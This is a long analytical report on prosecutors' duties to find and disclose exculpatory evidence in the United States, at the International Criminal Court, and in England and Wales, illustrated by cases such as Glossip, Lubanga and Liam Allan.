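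The state released eight boxes of withheld documents almost two decades later, and began to do so only after a bipartisan group of Oklahoma legislators had commissioned a law firm to investigate the case. Oklahoma's attorney general then agreed that Glossip should have a new trial, but the state's highest criminal court refused, partly because it thought the defence knew or should have known about the lithium. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in February 2025, by five votes to three according to SCOTUSblog's *Glossip v. Oklahoma*. The majority held that the duty to correct a lie falls on the state, not the defence. Angela Reaney, a criminal defence lawyer, reports that Oklahoma decided to try Glossip again for murder without seeking the death penalty.

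Under *Napue*, a defendant who shows that the prosecution knowingly let false testimony stand ordinarily gets a new trial unless the state proves beyond reasonable doubt that the testimony made no difference. If Sneed had never been asked about a psychiatrist, Glossip would have had to rely on *Brady* and show that the medical record would probably have mattered. Even under *Napue*'s more generous test, he needed proof of what the prosecutor knew, which came from handwritten notes that she might easily have thrown away.

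### What the exonerations show

The largest body of evidence on how American officials treat exculpatory material comes from wrongful convictions. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2021), which the National Registry of Exonerations first released in 2020, examined the cases of 2,400 people whom officials had cleared since 1989 on the basis of new evidence. Official misconduct contributed to 54 percent of the convictions. The most common kind, concealing exculpatory evidence, occurred in 44 percent of all the cases.

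A researcher at the registry later filed the full study with a Florida court, attached to *Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes* (Weinstock Paredes, 2023). The study found that prosecutors took part in the concealment in 73 percent of the cases with hidden evidence and police officers in 33 percent, with some overlap. The hidden evidence included impeachment evidence in 80 percent of these cases, often a deal that gave a witness a reason to testify. In 12 percent of all exonerations, officials had hidden evidence about another suspect. The researchers didn't ask whether each item was material, partly because they doubted they could apply the test consistently.

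The rate of official misconduct in exonerations has been higher in recent years, at 71 percent in 2024 (MSUToday, 2025). For 2025 the registry counted 70 such cases, or 72 percent, and in 55 of them officials had failed to disclose exculpatory evidence, according to an extract in Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026). These figures don't show that prosecutors have become less honest, because exonerations come on average more than a decade after conviction, and several of the 2025 cases go back to one Chicago detective's work in the 1980s.

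None of these figures gives the rate of concealment in ordinary prosecutions. Discovering hidden evidence is one of the main ways to overturn a conviction, so cases with concealment are more likely to end up in the registry. A more important limitation for a duty of objectivity is that the study counted only evidence that officials had and hid. If an officer never opened the phone, she would have nothing to conceal, and the case might be recorded as a mistaken identification with no misconduct. The study does mention this problem when it discusses resources: overloaded police don't look for evidence that clears a suspect, and overworked defence lawyers can't make up for it.

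### Discipline and immunity

Prosecutors rarely face discipline for concealing evidence. The registry's researchers knew of discipline in only 4 percent of the exonerations that involved misconduct by a prosecutor, compared with 19 percent for police and 47 percent for forensic analysts. Prosecutors' offices had fired two people, and courts and bar authorities had disbarred three.

A wrongly convicted person usually can't sue the prosecutor either. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the Supreme Court gave prosecutors absolute immunity from civil claims over their work as advocates, so a court must dismiss such a claim even if the prosecutor acted maliciously. The Court feared that lawsuits from angry defendants would distract honest prosecutors and make them timid. The facts of the case gave that fear some support. After convicting Paul Imbler at trial, the prosecutor, Richard Pachtman, wrote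 to the governor of California about new evidence that helped Imbler. Imbler used the letter to win his freedom, then sued Pachtman.

The Court also guessed that criminal charges and professional discipline would deter dishonest prosecutors, but the registry's figures are evidence against this. Disciplinary bodies depend partly on judges to report misconduct, and ProPublica's *Report Says Prosecutors Rarely Pay Price for Mistakes and Misconduct* found that judges almost never do. Gershman proposes to lift the immunity when a prosecutor deliberately suppresses exculpatory evidence. A court dismissed Cousin's lawsuit against Jordan on grounds of immunity. Under Gershman's proposal, the lawsuit could have gone ahead if Cousin could show that Jordan had acted in bad faith.

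Suing the office is also difficult. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison in Louisiana, 14 of them on death row. Weeks before his execution date, an investigator found a laboratory report that prosecutors had withheld. Thompson had been convicted of two crimes, one of them a robbery, and the report showed that the robber had a different blood type from his. A jury awarded him $14 million against the New Orleans district attorney's office for failing to train its staff in *Brady*. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. It held that one violation did not prove the office had been deliberately indifferent to the need for training. Louisiana courts had overturned four of the office's convictions over *Brady* violations in the previous ten years, but the majority thought those cases were too different to serve as a warning because none involved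 a laboratory report. The same office had prosecuted Kyles and Cousin.

### Should a prosecutor try to win?

Bruce Green, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, has given what Ortman calls the leading theoretical account of the duty to seek justice. Green derives the duty from whom the prosecutor represents. A private client may want to win by any lawful means, but the state has an interest in sparing the innocent and treating people fairly as well as in punishing the guilty. A prosecutor who convicts an innocent person has failed her own client. Ortman thinks this is difficult in practice because lawyers learn to leave moral choices to their clients, and the state is an abstraction that can't make them. He would require prosecutors to hold a separate licence, with its own training and discipline.

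Fish (2018) argues in *Against Adversary Prosecution* that the profession should stop treating prosecutors as adversaries altogether. He opens with an Alabama district attorney who heard strong evidence that death-row prisoner Walter McMillian was innocent and replied that his job was to defend the conviction. American prosecutors choose the charges, control much of the evidence and set the terms of plea bargains. Fish finds it ironic that they are partisans while German prosecutors, who have less power over the outcome, are supposed to be neutral. He thinks American prosecutors should apply the law without caring who wins and, where the law leaves them a choice, answer publicly for the values they pursue.

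Defenders of adversary prosecution reply that two zealous advocates are better at finding the truth than one official who tries to be fair to everyone. Each side has a reason to look for evidence the other would rather ignore, and to attack weak evidence that a neutral official might let pass. Nowak's proposal to let German prosecutors argue one side at trial rests on a similar doubt about neutrality. Fish considers the truth-finding argument the best one for adversary prosecution, but answers that a neutral prosecutor can still gather and present evidence, if perhaps with less zeal, and that few cases reach a contested trial.

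His second answer is hard to rebut. At least 95 percent of criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, and in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not disclose impeachment evidence before a plea. Many defendants therefore plead guilty before the contest begins, without knowing how weak the witnesses are. The contest also requires both sides to be able to investigate, but in the assault case only the police have the messages that the complainant sent to her friends. Although zeal on both sides is a good reason for vigorous argument in court, it is a poor reason for a one-sided search of a phone that only the police hold.

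### Opening the file

Open-file discovery makes the prosecutor's character less important because it leaves her little choice about what to disclose. She gives the defence the whole investigative file, usually without her own legal notes, and the defence decides what helps. North Carolina adopted it for serious cases in 2004, after Alan Gell had spent years on death row. Prosecutors had withheld statements from witnesses who remembered seeing the victim alive when Gell was already in jail.

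Texas followed in 2013 with a law named after Michael Morton, whom a jury wrongly convicted in 1987 of murdering his wife. The district attorney, Ken Anderson, had concealed evidence that could have led to the real killer, who murdered another woman in 1988. The registry's researchers guess that Anderson believed Morton was guilty and hid evidence routinely. Anderson eventually spent four days in jail. The Texas law gives the defence access to police reports and witness statements on request, and requires prosecutors to disclose exculpatory and impeachment evidence even if it is not material. Both sides must also confirm what the state has disclosed before a defendant pleads guilty. Canada has had a similar rule nationwide since *R. v. Stinchcombe* (1991), in which its Supreme Court held that the Crown must disclose all relevant information, whether or not it intends to use it.

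North Carolina's law soon proved useful. In 2006 the Durham district attorney, Michael Nifong, charged three Duke University lacrosse players with rape. A laboratory had found DNA from several other men on the complainant's body and clothing, and none from the players, but its report left out the other men's DNA. The defence obtained nearly 2,000 pages of the laboratory's data, and one of the lawyers taught himself enough genetics to find the missing results. The state dropped the charges and Nifong lost his law licence. Under *Brady* alone, the defence would have depended on Nifong to decide that the results were material.

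Few defendants have lawyers with that much time for one case. Prosecutors also worry that an open file exposes witnesses to intimidation. Judges can restrict access to sensitive material, such as the complainant's private messages, but somebody then has to decide what the defence may see, which restores some of the discretion the reform was meant to remove. Like a German case file, an open file omits whatever the police never looked for. Because exonerations take so long, the registry can't yet show whether the Texas law has prevented many wrongful convictions.

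The registry's researchers conclude that open files may reduce some kinds of misconduct if someone enforces the rules. They expect more from rules on how the police gather evidence, such as requiring them to record interrogations, because these improve the investigation itself. By 2019, 24 states and the federal government required recording, up from two states in 2002. A comparable rule for phone searches would make officers record what they searched for, so the defence could see that they had looked only for threats.

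## Has the International Criminal Court's prosecutor investigated both sides equally?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its prosecutor has a duty of objectivity much like the German one, but its trials resemble American ones. Since 2008 the court's judges have criticised the prosecutor's investigations in case after case. They have seldom given the accused any remedy for a poor investigation except an acquittal, often years later.

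### A civil-law duty in an adversarial trial

Article 54(1)(a) of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires the prosecutor to establish the truth and to "investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally". The trial is largely adversarial, though professional judges decide it without a jury. Stewart (2014), then deputy prosecutor, wrote in *Fair Trial Rights under the Rome Statute from a Prosecution Perspective* that the prosecutor is a party and therefore not neutral, but may not pursue a conviction by any means available.

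Article 67(2) also requires the prosecutor to give the defence any evidence in her possession or control that she believes to be exculpatory. In case of doubt, the judges decide. Unlike an American prosecutor under *Brady*, she doesn't have to predict the verdict. But the duty depends on what she believes, so it would not cover the 12 messages if nobody had read them.

Article 54(3)(e) can conflict with both duties. It allows the prosecutor to promise confidentiality to a source if she uses the material only to generate new evidence. For example, an aid agency might give investigators a secret report that names a village so that they can go there and find their own witnesses.

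*Specific duties*, a chapter of the code of conduct that the ICC prosecutor issued for the office in 2013, requires staff to investigate guilt and innocence equally at every step of planning and carrying out investigations and prosecutions. Staff must make all necessary and reasonable inquiries and disclose the results as a fair trial requires, whether the results point to guilt or innocence. They may not prosecute anyone they believe to be innocent, and they must report concerns that could make an earlier conviction unsafe.

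### Documents the judges could not read

Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader from the Ituri region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was the first person tried at the ICC. The prosecutor accused him of recruiting children under 15 and using them as soldiers in 2002 and 2003. Less than two weeks before the trial was due to start, the prosecution still had 207 items it could not give the defence. According to the ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008), about 95 were potentially exculpatory and the other 112 were relevant to preparing the defence. The United Nations had supplied 156 of the 207 items in confidence. The withheld material included signs that Lubanga had acted under duress, had tried to demobilise child soldiers and had too little control over the people who committed the crimes.

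The prosecution had routinely collected confidential material. One of its lawyers told the judges that it had wanted the documents quickly, so that it could pick out what it needed for the trial and then ask the sources for permission to use it. The lawyer said the prosecution had never meant to use the documents only as leads. The judges called this "a wholesale and serious abuse" of Article 54(3)(e). The sources did not let even the judges see most of the documents, so the judges could not tell whether a trial without that material would be fair.

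The prosecution argued that none of the withheld evidence would affect the verdict, and that it had already disclosed similar material. The judges replied that it was for them to decide whether the evidence would affect the verdict, and they strongly doubted that similar evidence could ever be an adequate substitute. On 13 June 2008 they stayed (halted) the proceedings. They did so with "great reluctance", partly because the victims would lose their chance to be heard. They added that a violation of the accused's rights was enough to justify a stay, even without bad faith.

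In July the trial judges ordered Lubanga's release, but he remained in custody while the prosecutor appealed. In September the trial judges refused to lift the stay. One objection, according to International Law Observer's *Trial Chamber maintains stay of proceedings in Lubanga case*, was that under the conditions then on offer, the appeal judges would have seen only a redacted version of any ruling on the documents. The appeal judges confirmed the stay in October, but the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) explains that the trial judges could lift it if a fair trial became possible. By then the sources had agreed to let the judges see everything. The trial judges lifted the stay in November because the reasons for it had "fallen away", according to the ICC's *Stay of proceedings in the Lubanga case is lifted*, and the trial opened on 26 January 2009.

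The stay got the documents to the judges within months, after nine months of hearings and orders had failed. This remedy for a failure of disclosure was easy to apply because the prosecution's own staff had read, sorted and counted the documents. Police forces could face a similar problem with AI if they licensed a database or search tool on terms that prevented a court from examining it.

### Witnesses found by intermediaries

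The prosecution's investigators had relied on intermediaries, local people who put them in touch with witnesses. During the trial, the defence alleged that some intermediaries had coached witnesses to lie. The judges ordered the prosecution to tell the defence the identity of one of them, known as Intermediary 143. The prosecution did not comply because it wanted to protect the person first, and in July 2010 the judges stayed the case again and ordered Lubanga's release.

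JURIST's *ICC to continue proceedings against Congo militia leader Lubanga* (2010) reported that the appeal judges reversed that decision in October, allowing the trial to continue. They agreed that the prosecutor had to obey the trial judges' orders, but held that the judges should have tried lesser sanctions before halting the case. Lubanga then asked for a permanent stay, arguing that the prosecution had abused the court's process, but the judges refused, as JusticeInfo's *WHY LUBANGA'S TRIAL RESUMES* (2011) reported.

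The court's judges convicted Thomas Lubanga in March 2012. They criticised the prosecution for delegating its investigation to intermediaries whom it hardly supervised. Because of these failings, they refused to rely on the testimony of most of the alleged child soldiers it had called, but other evidence, including videos of young recruits, was still enough to convict him.

### What investigators had not looked into

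In *The Prosecutor's Obligation to Investigate Incriminating and Exonerating Circumstances Equally*, Buisman (2014) tested the prosecutor's record against Article 54(1)(a). Caroline Buisman had defended Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, at the court. She examined the cases then before the court, except one that had barely begun. They concerned Congo, Darfur, Kenya, Ivory Coast and the Central African Republic.

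Some of Buisman's most detailed examples come from the joint trial of Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The defence said that a military structure set up by the Congolese government had played a part in the attack, and Ngudjolo's lawyers also blamed Uganda. Buisman thought this was a good reason to interview Ugandan officers. The prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, visited Zumbe, where Ngudjolo had been based, in July 2009, but nobody from the team prosecuting the case went with him. In the Kenyan cases, William Ruto's lawyers said investigators could easily have found evidence that he was elsewhere during the planning meetings he was alleged to have attended.

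Buisman concluded that every investigation had been incomplete and that the prosecutor had not met the duty of objectivity. She found them lacking on incriminating as well as exonerating evidence, which suggests poor investigation more than a consistent bias toward guilt. She argues that competence and diligence require prosecutors to investigate thoroughly and examine the resulting evidence critically, so they cannot meet the duty by neglecting both sides equally.

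She drew partly on defence briefs and on her own experience as defence counsel, neither of which is neutral. But the judges had made several of the same criticisms. When they acquitted Ngudjolo in December 2012, they wrote that the prosecution should have visited the places where he had lived and where the attackers had allegedly prepared. They also named officers whose evidence might have helped, and noted that the defence, not the prosecution, had produced documents on the age and military status of prosecution witnesses.

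A year earlier, judges had refused to send Callixte Mbarushimana, an alleged leader of a Rwandan rebel group, to trial. They complained that some investigators had asked leading questions and shown impatience or disappointment when witnesses did not confirm the investigators' theory. This is stronger evidence of a bias toward guilt than a missed site visit, because it appears in the interview transcripts.

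In June 2013 the judges considering charges against Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Ivory Coast, found the evidence too thin and too dependent on press articles and human rights groups' reports. They did not regard such material as the product of a full investigation under Article 54(1)(a). They adjourned the hearing and asked the prosecutor to consider looking for more evidence. One judge dissented because she thought selecting the case was the prosecutor's job.

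### Danger, money and unhelpful governments

The prosecution's best defence is that it works in places where ordinary police methods may get people killed. It told the judges in *Lubanga* that it could not have opened the Congo investigation without the UN's confidential information, and that the UN and other groups had to protect their staff during the war. It had also collected much of the material before it chose a suspect, so it could not yet know what would be exculpatory. The appeal judges accepted this last difficulty, but not that it justified promising to keep documents from the court.

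Stewart adds that disclosure can put witnesses and their families in grave danger, and that the defence has its own duty to investigate. A prosecutor has not broken Article 54 simply because the defence found something first, since even a sensible search can miss things. This argument is weaker when the prosecutor missed a step as simple as checking a witness's age.

The court has no police force and depends on states for access. It cannot compel a state to hand over evidence that the state withholds on grounds of national security. Zemach (2014) points out that the judges can then draw conclusions in the defendant's favour or stay the case, but argues that in practice these powers do not guarantee a fair trial. The prosecution blamed a lack of government cooperation for its difficulties in Kenya. But Buisman notes that the prosecutor was saying publicly that Kenya was cooperating fully when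 judges confirmed the charges, and for a considerable time afterwards.

Buisman also doubts that anyone could apply Article 54(1)(a) effectively, and suggests that the defence is better placed to find exonerating evidence. People who support the accused may distrust the prosecution and talk more freely to his lawyers. But defence lawyers start late. The prosecutor opened the Congo investigation in June 2004, but Katanga had no permanent counsel until November 2007, and his lawyers couldn't recover evidence that had disappeared by then. They also had to wait two weeks to see possible witnesses in a Kinshasa prison. The court cut its legal aid budget in 2012, though it spared the money for defence investigations.

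Longer stays in the field would help both sides of an investigation. In 2020, independent experts who reviewed the court at its member states' request recommended that the prosecutor's investigators have a stronger field presence. This would reduce the need for intermediaries, but it would cost money and expose more staff to danger.

### What judges did about a poor search

In the case against Uhuru Kenyatta, later president of Kenya, the prosecution failed to disclose an affidavit in which a key witness contradicted himself. In April 2013 the judges attributed this to a grave mistake and a deficient system of internal review. They reprimanded the prosecutor and made her office review the whole case file and certify that it had done so. A majority also found that the prosecution should have investigated more thoroughly before it asked judges to confirm the charges. One judge wrote that the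 prosecution had not complied with Article 54(1)(a). The court still let the case continue, but the prosecutor dropped it for lack of evidence in December 2014.

A filing by the Yekatom Defence (2024) collects other rulings on Article 54. In 2014 judges in a Darfur case said that they could review whether the prosecutor had investigated both sides, but would not rule on each investigative choice. The ruling that went furthest came in 2015, during Ruto's trial, when the judges granted a defence request that the prosecution make reasonable efforts to obtain potentially exculpatory information it did not have. They also rejected the idea that the prosecution was best placed to judge whether it had done its duty. The ruling gave the defence a direct remedy for a failure to search, but the defence had to know roughly what was missing before it could ask.

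The judges trying Alfred Yekatom, a militia leader from the Central African Republic, took a narrower view. His lawyers argued that witnesses and intermediaries had invented evidence that he used child soldiers, and that the prosecution had ignored obvious warnings. The lawyers said it had known since 2016 that people had fraudulently presented children as former fighters in demobilisation programmes. In April 2024 the judges refused to exclude the evidence, and said they had only "a very limited role" in reviewing compliance with Article 54(1).

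Heinze (2025), in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, summarises the judges' reasons. They saw no sign that investigators should have detected the alleged fraud at the time, and found no causal link between any breach and the evidence. They also held that the duty to look for exonerating circumstances applied only during the investigation stage, after which the prosecution could concentrate on proving its charges. Heinze calls the limits they placed on the duty controversial, and earlier appeal judges had said that the duty to establish the truth continues after judges confirm the charges. The narrower rule is hard to defend when, as here, the signs of fraud emerge during the trial.

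In July 2025 the same judges convicted Yekatom of 20 other counts but acquitted him, by a majority, of using child soldiers. They had found that some birth certificates were forged or overwritten, and that some witnesses described fighting under commanders who were already dead. They refused to rely on four alleged child soldiers for any finding of fact. A dissenting judge thought the inconsistencies were minor. The weaknesses his lawyers had raised therefore helped Yekatom only as reasons to doubt the evidence.

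That kind of protection comes late. Ngudjolo spent almost five years in custody before his acquittal, and Gbagbo spent more than seven. Judges confirmed the charges against Gbagbo in 2014, after the prosecutor had added evidence, and other judges acquitted him in 2019. The prosecution withdrew its charges against another Central African militia leader, Maxime Mokom, in October 2023, 19 months after his surrender to the court. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that the prosecution cited a lack of evidence and witnesses.

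Member states can also remove a prosecutor for serious misconduct or a serious breach of duty. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the ICC, reports that they did so for the first time in July 2026, when 82 states voted to remove Karim Khan. The case against him concerned allegations of sexual harassment, which he denied, not how he conducted investigations.

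## Why did rape prosecutions collapse in England and Wales in 2017 and 2018?

English law requires more of investigators than American law does. The police must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions, must give the defence any material that might help it. In December 2017 a rape prosecution in London nevertheless collapsed because of messages the police had held for about 21 months. Prosecutors then checked thousands of other cases. By mid-February 2018 they had stopped 47 in which someone had mishandled unused material or dealt with it late.

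### From the police file to the defence

Parliament passed the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* after a series of miscarriages of justice. According to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), repeated failures to disclose evidence had contributed to several of them. The Act and its code of practice divide the work of disclosure between the police and the prosecutor.

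The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020) requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, "whether these point towards or away from the suspect". The edition in force in 2017 used the same words. This is a duty of objectivity, but the investigator decides what counts as reasonable, with a prosecutor's help if necessary. Officers must keep anything that may have a bearing on the offence, the suspect or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not affect the case. They must also record relevant negative information, such as accounts from people who were at the scene and noticed nothing unusual.

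A disclosure officer then lists the unused material on two schedules, one for ordinary items and one for sensitive items such as the identity of an informant. The defence normally receives only the first. Each description should be detailed enough for the prosecutor to decide whether she needs to see the item. The officer also points out anything that may help the defence and certifies that, to the best of his knowledge, he has revealed all the relevant material. In the assault case, he could list the 60,000 messages as a single block, but he would have to list the 12 separately, which he can do only if someone has found them.

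The prosecutor then applies the disclosure test in section 3. The 1996 version required her to disclose material that "in the prosecutor's opinion" might undermine her case. Since 2005 she has had to disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining her case or assisting the accused. The 12 messages would easily pass this test. But section 3 covers only material that she possesses or has inspected, so she depends on the police to tell her what else exists.

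The code treats the investigator, the officer in charge and the disclosure officer as separate roles, but allows one person to fill all three. In ordinary Crown Court cases, the officer in charge usually wrote the list too, according to *Making it fair* (2017), a joint report by the inspectorates for prosecutors (HMCPSI) and the police (HMIC). An officer who had searched the phone for threats and missed the 12 messages would probably still think it held nothing useful when he wrote the list. The prosecutor couldn't discover the mistake from that officer's description.

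Some forces had tried to fix this by giving the list to office staff. The staff wrote better descriptions, but the reports that picked out helpful items were often no better than before. The inspectors did not recommend the arrangement, because staff who had not worked on an investigation might overlook relevant material and would find it harder to judge what could help the defence.

### The trial of Liam Allan

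In January 2016 a woman told the Metropolitan Police that Liam Allan, a student, had raped and sexually assaulted her several times. He said the relationship was consensual. She gave the police her phone, and the officer in charge sent it to a laboratory to recover deleted messages. The copy of the phone held more than 57,000 lines of message data, according to the Metropolitan Police Service and Crown Prosecution Service's *A joint review of the disclosure process in the case of R v Allan* (2018). The officer searched the copy without recording how, and wrote in February that it contained nothing relevant.

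Prosecutors charged Allan a year later. The officer's schedule of unused material listed three items but not the phone. In June 2017 Allan's lawyers asked for his text messages with the complainant and for what she had written about the relationship on social media. The officer reported some Snapchat messages and told the prosecutor that a wider check was not "proportionate or necessary". In November the prosecution's barrister asked whether anyone had looked at the full copy of the phone, and accepted the officer's assurance that it contained nothing relevant.

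Another barrister took over just before the trial and received the same assurance. The defence asked for the copy again, and the prosecution barrister handed it over on 28 November, the day the complainant gave evidence. Allan's barrister found messages in it that undermined the case, including some to friends suggesting that the complainant had pestered Allan for casual sex, as ITV News' *'Urgent' police review after rape trial collapses* (2017) reported. The judge discharged the jury on 30 November, and two weeks later the CPS dropped the case. Allan, who was 22, had spent almost two years on bail, according to Police Professional's *MPS to conduct urgent review after rape trial halted*. The judge warned of serious miscarriages of justice after hearing that prosecutors sometimes withheld material to save money.

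The joint review found no evidence that anyone had withheld the messages deliberately, and attributed the failure to "error, lack of challenge, and lack of knowledge". The police and the CPS were judging their own staff, but the chronology supports their conclusion. An officer who wanted to bury the messages is unlikely to have asked a laboratory to recover deleted ones, or to have mentioned the phone in a crime report that went to the prosecutor. In an email after the trial, the officer wrote that he examined so many phones that he had wrongly assured himself that he "had looked through this entire download".

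A detective inspector, two prosecutors and two barristers handled the case after the officer's search. Most relied on his word, and the prosecutor who authorised the charge never asked about the phone. Official guidelines already said that police should record their search terms and share them with both sides. If he had done so, his colleagues could have seen which messages he had never read. The amount of data explains how he missed something but is a poor excuse for the 21 months, because the defence found the messages within two days of getting the copy.

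### Twenty-nine missing messages

A week after the CPS dropped Allan's case, the Court of Appeal quashed Danny Kay's 2013 rape conviction in *Kay v R* (2017). Kay said that the sex had been consensual. The police had asked the complainant to retrieve her Facebook conversation with him, and the jury saw three printed pages of it, with 29 messages missing.

The missing messages changed the meaning of those that remained. In the version the jury saw, the complainant said she was nearly 17 and Kay, who was 20, appeared to answer "me too". The prosecution questioned him hard about this apparent lie. In the full conversation, he was replying to her message that she was single. A later "sorry" looked like an apology for the alleged rape, but he had written it after she asked why he was ignoring her. The complainant denied deleting individual messages to mislead anyone.

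Kay knew the conversation was incomplete and repeatedly urged the prosecution to obtain the rest. The police had his phone and laptop and, as the judges noted, could have opened his account. The jury convicted him by ten votes to two, and he received a sentence of four and a half years. In 2014 his brother's partner found the missing messages in an archive folder.

Allan's messages were already on a police system, so proper disclosure would have been enough to help him. Kay also needed someone to search for the full conversation, because it was not among the prosecution's papers and a rule about handing over existing papers would not have produced it.

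### Inspectors had warned about the lists

*Making it fair* appeared in July 2017, four months before Allan's trial. The inspectors examined 146 Crown Court cases, 90 chosen at random and 56 in which the CPS had recorded that disclosure problems had stopped the case or disrupted the trial. Among the random cases, 18.9 percent had a fully compliant schedule of ordinary unused material, and 22.2 percent had a wholly inadequate one. In one rape investigation, police listed only an emergency call and the custody record, omitting forensic evidence, CCTV footage and travel-card records that they had gathered but the prosecution didn't use.

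Prosecutors rarely objected to such lists. The inspectors described a "culture of acceptance" in which prosecutors worked around bad lists instead of sending them back. Some marked items as not disclosable even though the descriptions didn't show what the items contained. When the defence sent a statement of its case, a prosecutor should have read it first and advised the police on what to look for, but this happened in only four of 69 cases.

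The problem extended beyond sexual offences and digital evidence. In one robbery case, the defendant said from the start that the supposed victim was a violent drug dealer who had robbed him. Nobody checked police intelligence until just before the trial, when a prosecution advocate did so and found that it confirmed his account. By then, the defendant had been in custody for more than six months.

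Police and CPS staff blamed a lack of time and money. HMCPSI and HMIC replied that some of the failures predated the recent budget cuts. They thought the Act was sound and blamed poor training and supervision, and weak communication between police and prosecutors. Their random sample is better evidence of routine practice than a few famous trials, but it measured the quality of the paperwork rather than the quality of the searches. An officer can search well but write a bad list, or write a neat list that omits messages he never found.

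### What 47 stopped cases can show

On 19 December 2017 prosecutors also dropped their case against Isaac Itiary, whom they had charged with raping a child. The police had disclosed relevant material only after his lawyers served their defence statement. The Independent's *Met Police announces review into how it investigates rape cases* (2017) reported that the detective in his case had also investigated Allan. In January 2018 the CPS announced a check of live rape and serious sexual assault prosecutions throughout England and Wales.

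The CPS (2018) reported that specialist lawyers had assessed 3,637 cases by 13 February. Its senior managers identified 47 cases stopped since 1 January that had issues with the disclosure of unused material. The CPS deliberately included cases in which disclosure was not the main reason for stopping, but *The great disclosure debate*, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, later described the 47 cases as discontinued because of disclosure issues.

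Prosecutors in 18 of the 47 cases had used a lower standard for urgent charges, which lets them charge a suspect before the police have finished investigating if he might, for example, flee or interfere with witnesses. Later evidence will sometimes undermine such a case even if everyone has done their job properly. In some of the cases the CPS reviewed, the complainant sent the damaging messages after the suspect was charged. Stopping a case means that the prosecutor no longer thinks a conviction is likely, not that the complaint was false.

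But the count also misses failures, because it leaves out any case in which no one had discovered the helpful messages by February. It covers six weeks, and many of the 3,637 cases were at an early stage, so 47 out of 3,637 (about 1.3 percent) is not a failure rate. The CPS believed that its normal checks would have stopped all 47 cases before trial, and it may be right, but those checks had not stopped Allan's.

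Routine statistics don't reliably count disclosure failures. The CPS's computer system allowed only one reason for each stopped case, and prosecutors had recorded just five of the 47 as disclosure failures. They also used the label wrongly. Of the 56 recorded disclosure failures that the 2017 inspectors examined, 23 were mislabelled, in some instances because prosecutors had stopped the case for another reason. The 47 cases are good evidence that Allan's case was not isolated, but they don't show how often the police miss evidence of innocence.

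### Andrew Malkinson and the undisclosed photographs

A jury convicted Andrew Malkinson in 2004 of raping a woman in Greater Manchester. No DNA evidence linked him to the attack, and the prosecution relied on witnesses who identified him. The victim remembered scratching her attacker's face hard enough to break a nail, but Malkinson had no such scratch. The defence did not receive police photographs of her hand that supported her memory, and did not know that two of the identifying witnesses had convictions for dishonesty.

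The Court of Appeal quashed Malkinson's conviction in 2023 after DNA testing pointed to another man, and held that the failures to disclose evidence also made the conviction unsafe. He had spent 17 years in prison. The withheld evidence consisted of a few photographs and some criminal records, which an officer could have reviewed in minutes. Better search software would not have solved this problem, because the police already had the material.

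The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, had twice refused to refer Andrew Malkinson's case, and has since apologised in *Chairman of Criminal Cases Review Commission offers unreserved apology to Andrew Malkinson*. Yet in 2016 it had named non-disclosure as the most frequent cause of the miscarriages it saw.

In April 2026 a court convicted another man, Paul Quinn. The same day, the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), said it was investigating five former officers for potential gross misconduct and one serving officer for possible misconduct. One of the former officers is also under criminal investigation. The IOPC's *Update on investigation into complaints made by Andrew Malkinson* (2026) says that disciplinary or criminal proceedings will not necessarily follow.

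### Making the search visible

In January 2018 the CPS, police chiefs and the College of Policing published a National Disclosure Improvement Plan, promising more training and earlier discussions between officers and prosecutors. From that March, prosecutors in Crown Court rape cases also had to prepare a disclosure management document. It shows the defence and the judge which lines of inquiry the police have followed, and which search terms they used on digital material and why. The defence can then suggest others. If Allan's lawyers had received such a document early in 2017, they could have asked why the police had not searched the complainant's messages to her friends.

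In October 2018 the CPS made disclosure part of the test for charging a suspect. Prosecutors must now consider whether the police have failed to pursue a line of inquiry that prosecutors had advised. A later revision of the police code added a presumption that certain records, including a complainant's earlier accounts, are likely to meet the disclosure test.

These changes seem to have helped, as HMCPSI's *Disclosure of unused material in the Crown Court* (2020) reported evidence of improvement. The inspectors left rape cases out of that follow-up and noted that, at the previous inspection, prosecutors had generally handled disclosure better in those cases than in others.

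### Demands for complainants' phones

The same changes gave the police a reason to ask for more phones. In 2019 forces introduced a standard consent form, which warned complainants that prosecutors might be unable to continue if they refused access. Privacy campaigners called the searches "digital strip searches". A phone may contain years of intimate conversations, photographs and medical information, much of it about other people. A complainant had to either expose all this or risk having her case dropped. Two women challenged the form with help from the Centre for Women's Justice, a legal charity, and the police withdrew it in 2020. That year the Court of Appeal also held that investigators need a proper reason to examine a complainant's phone and should first consider less intrusive methods.

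Completed rape prosecutions fell by more than half between 2016–17 and 2019–20. Campaigners blamed demands for complainants' phones, among other causes. The CPS had also set conviction-rate targets that could discourage prosecutors from taking on difficult cases.

The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 gave the police a specific power to extract data from phones that people hand over voluntarily. An officer must reasonably believe that the phone holds information relevant to a reasonable line of inquiry, and the extraction must be necessary and proportionate. The police may not put undue pressure on the owner, and must tell her in writing that they will not end the investigation merely because she refuses. The defence solicitor Odysseos (2026) writes in *Unused Material in Rape Allegations* that complainants can and often do refuse.

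Odysseos writes that when the police examine a suspect's phone, they usually look at his communication with the complainant. A similar limit on searches of the complainant's phone would protect much of her privacy, but it would not have helped Allan, because his trial ended over messages she had sent to friends. Searching her other conversations for his name and the relevant dates would intrude more, but far less than reading everything. Such a search can still miss a message that refers to him by a nickname. Parliament has accepted some risk of this kind to suspects for the sake of complainants.

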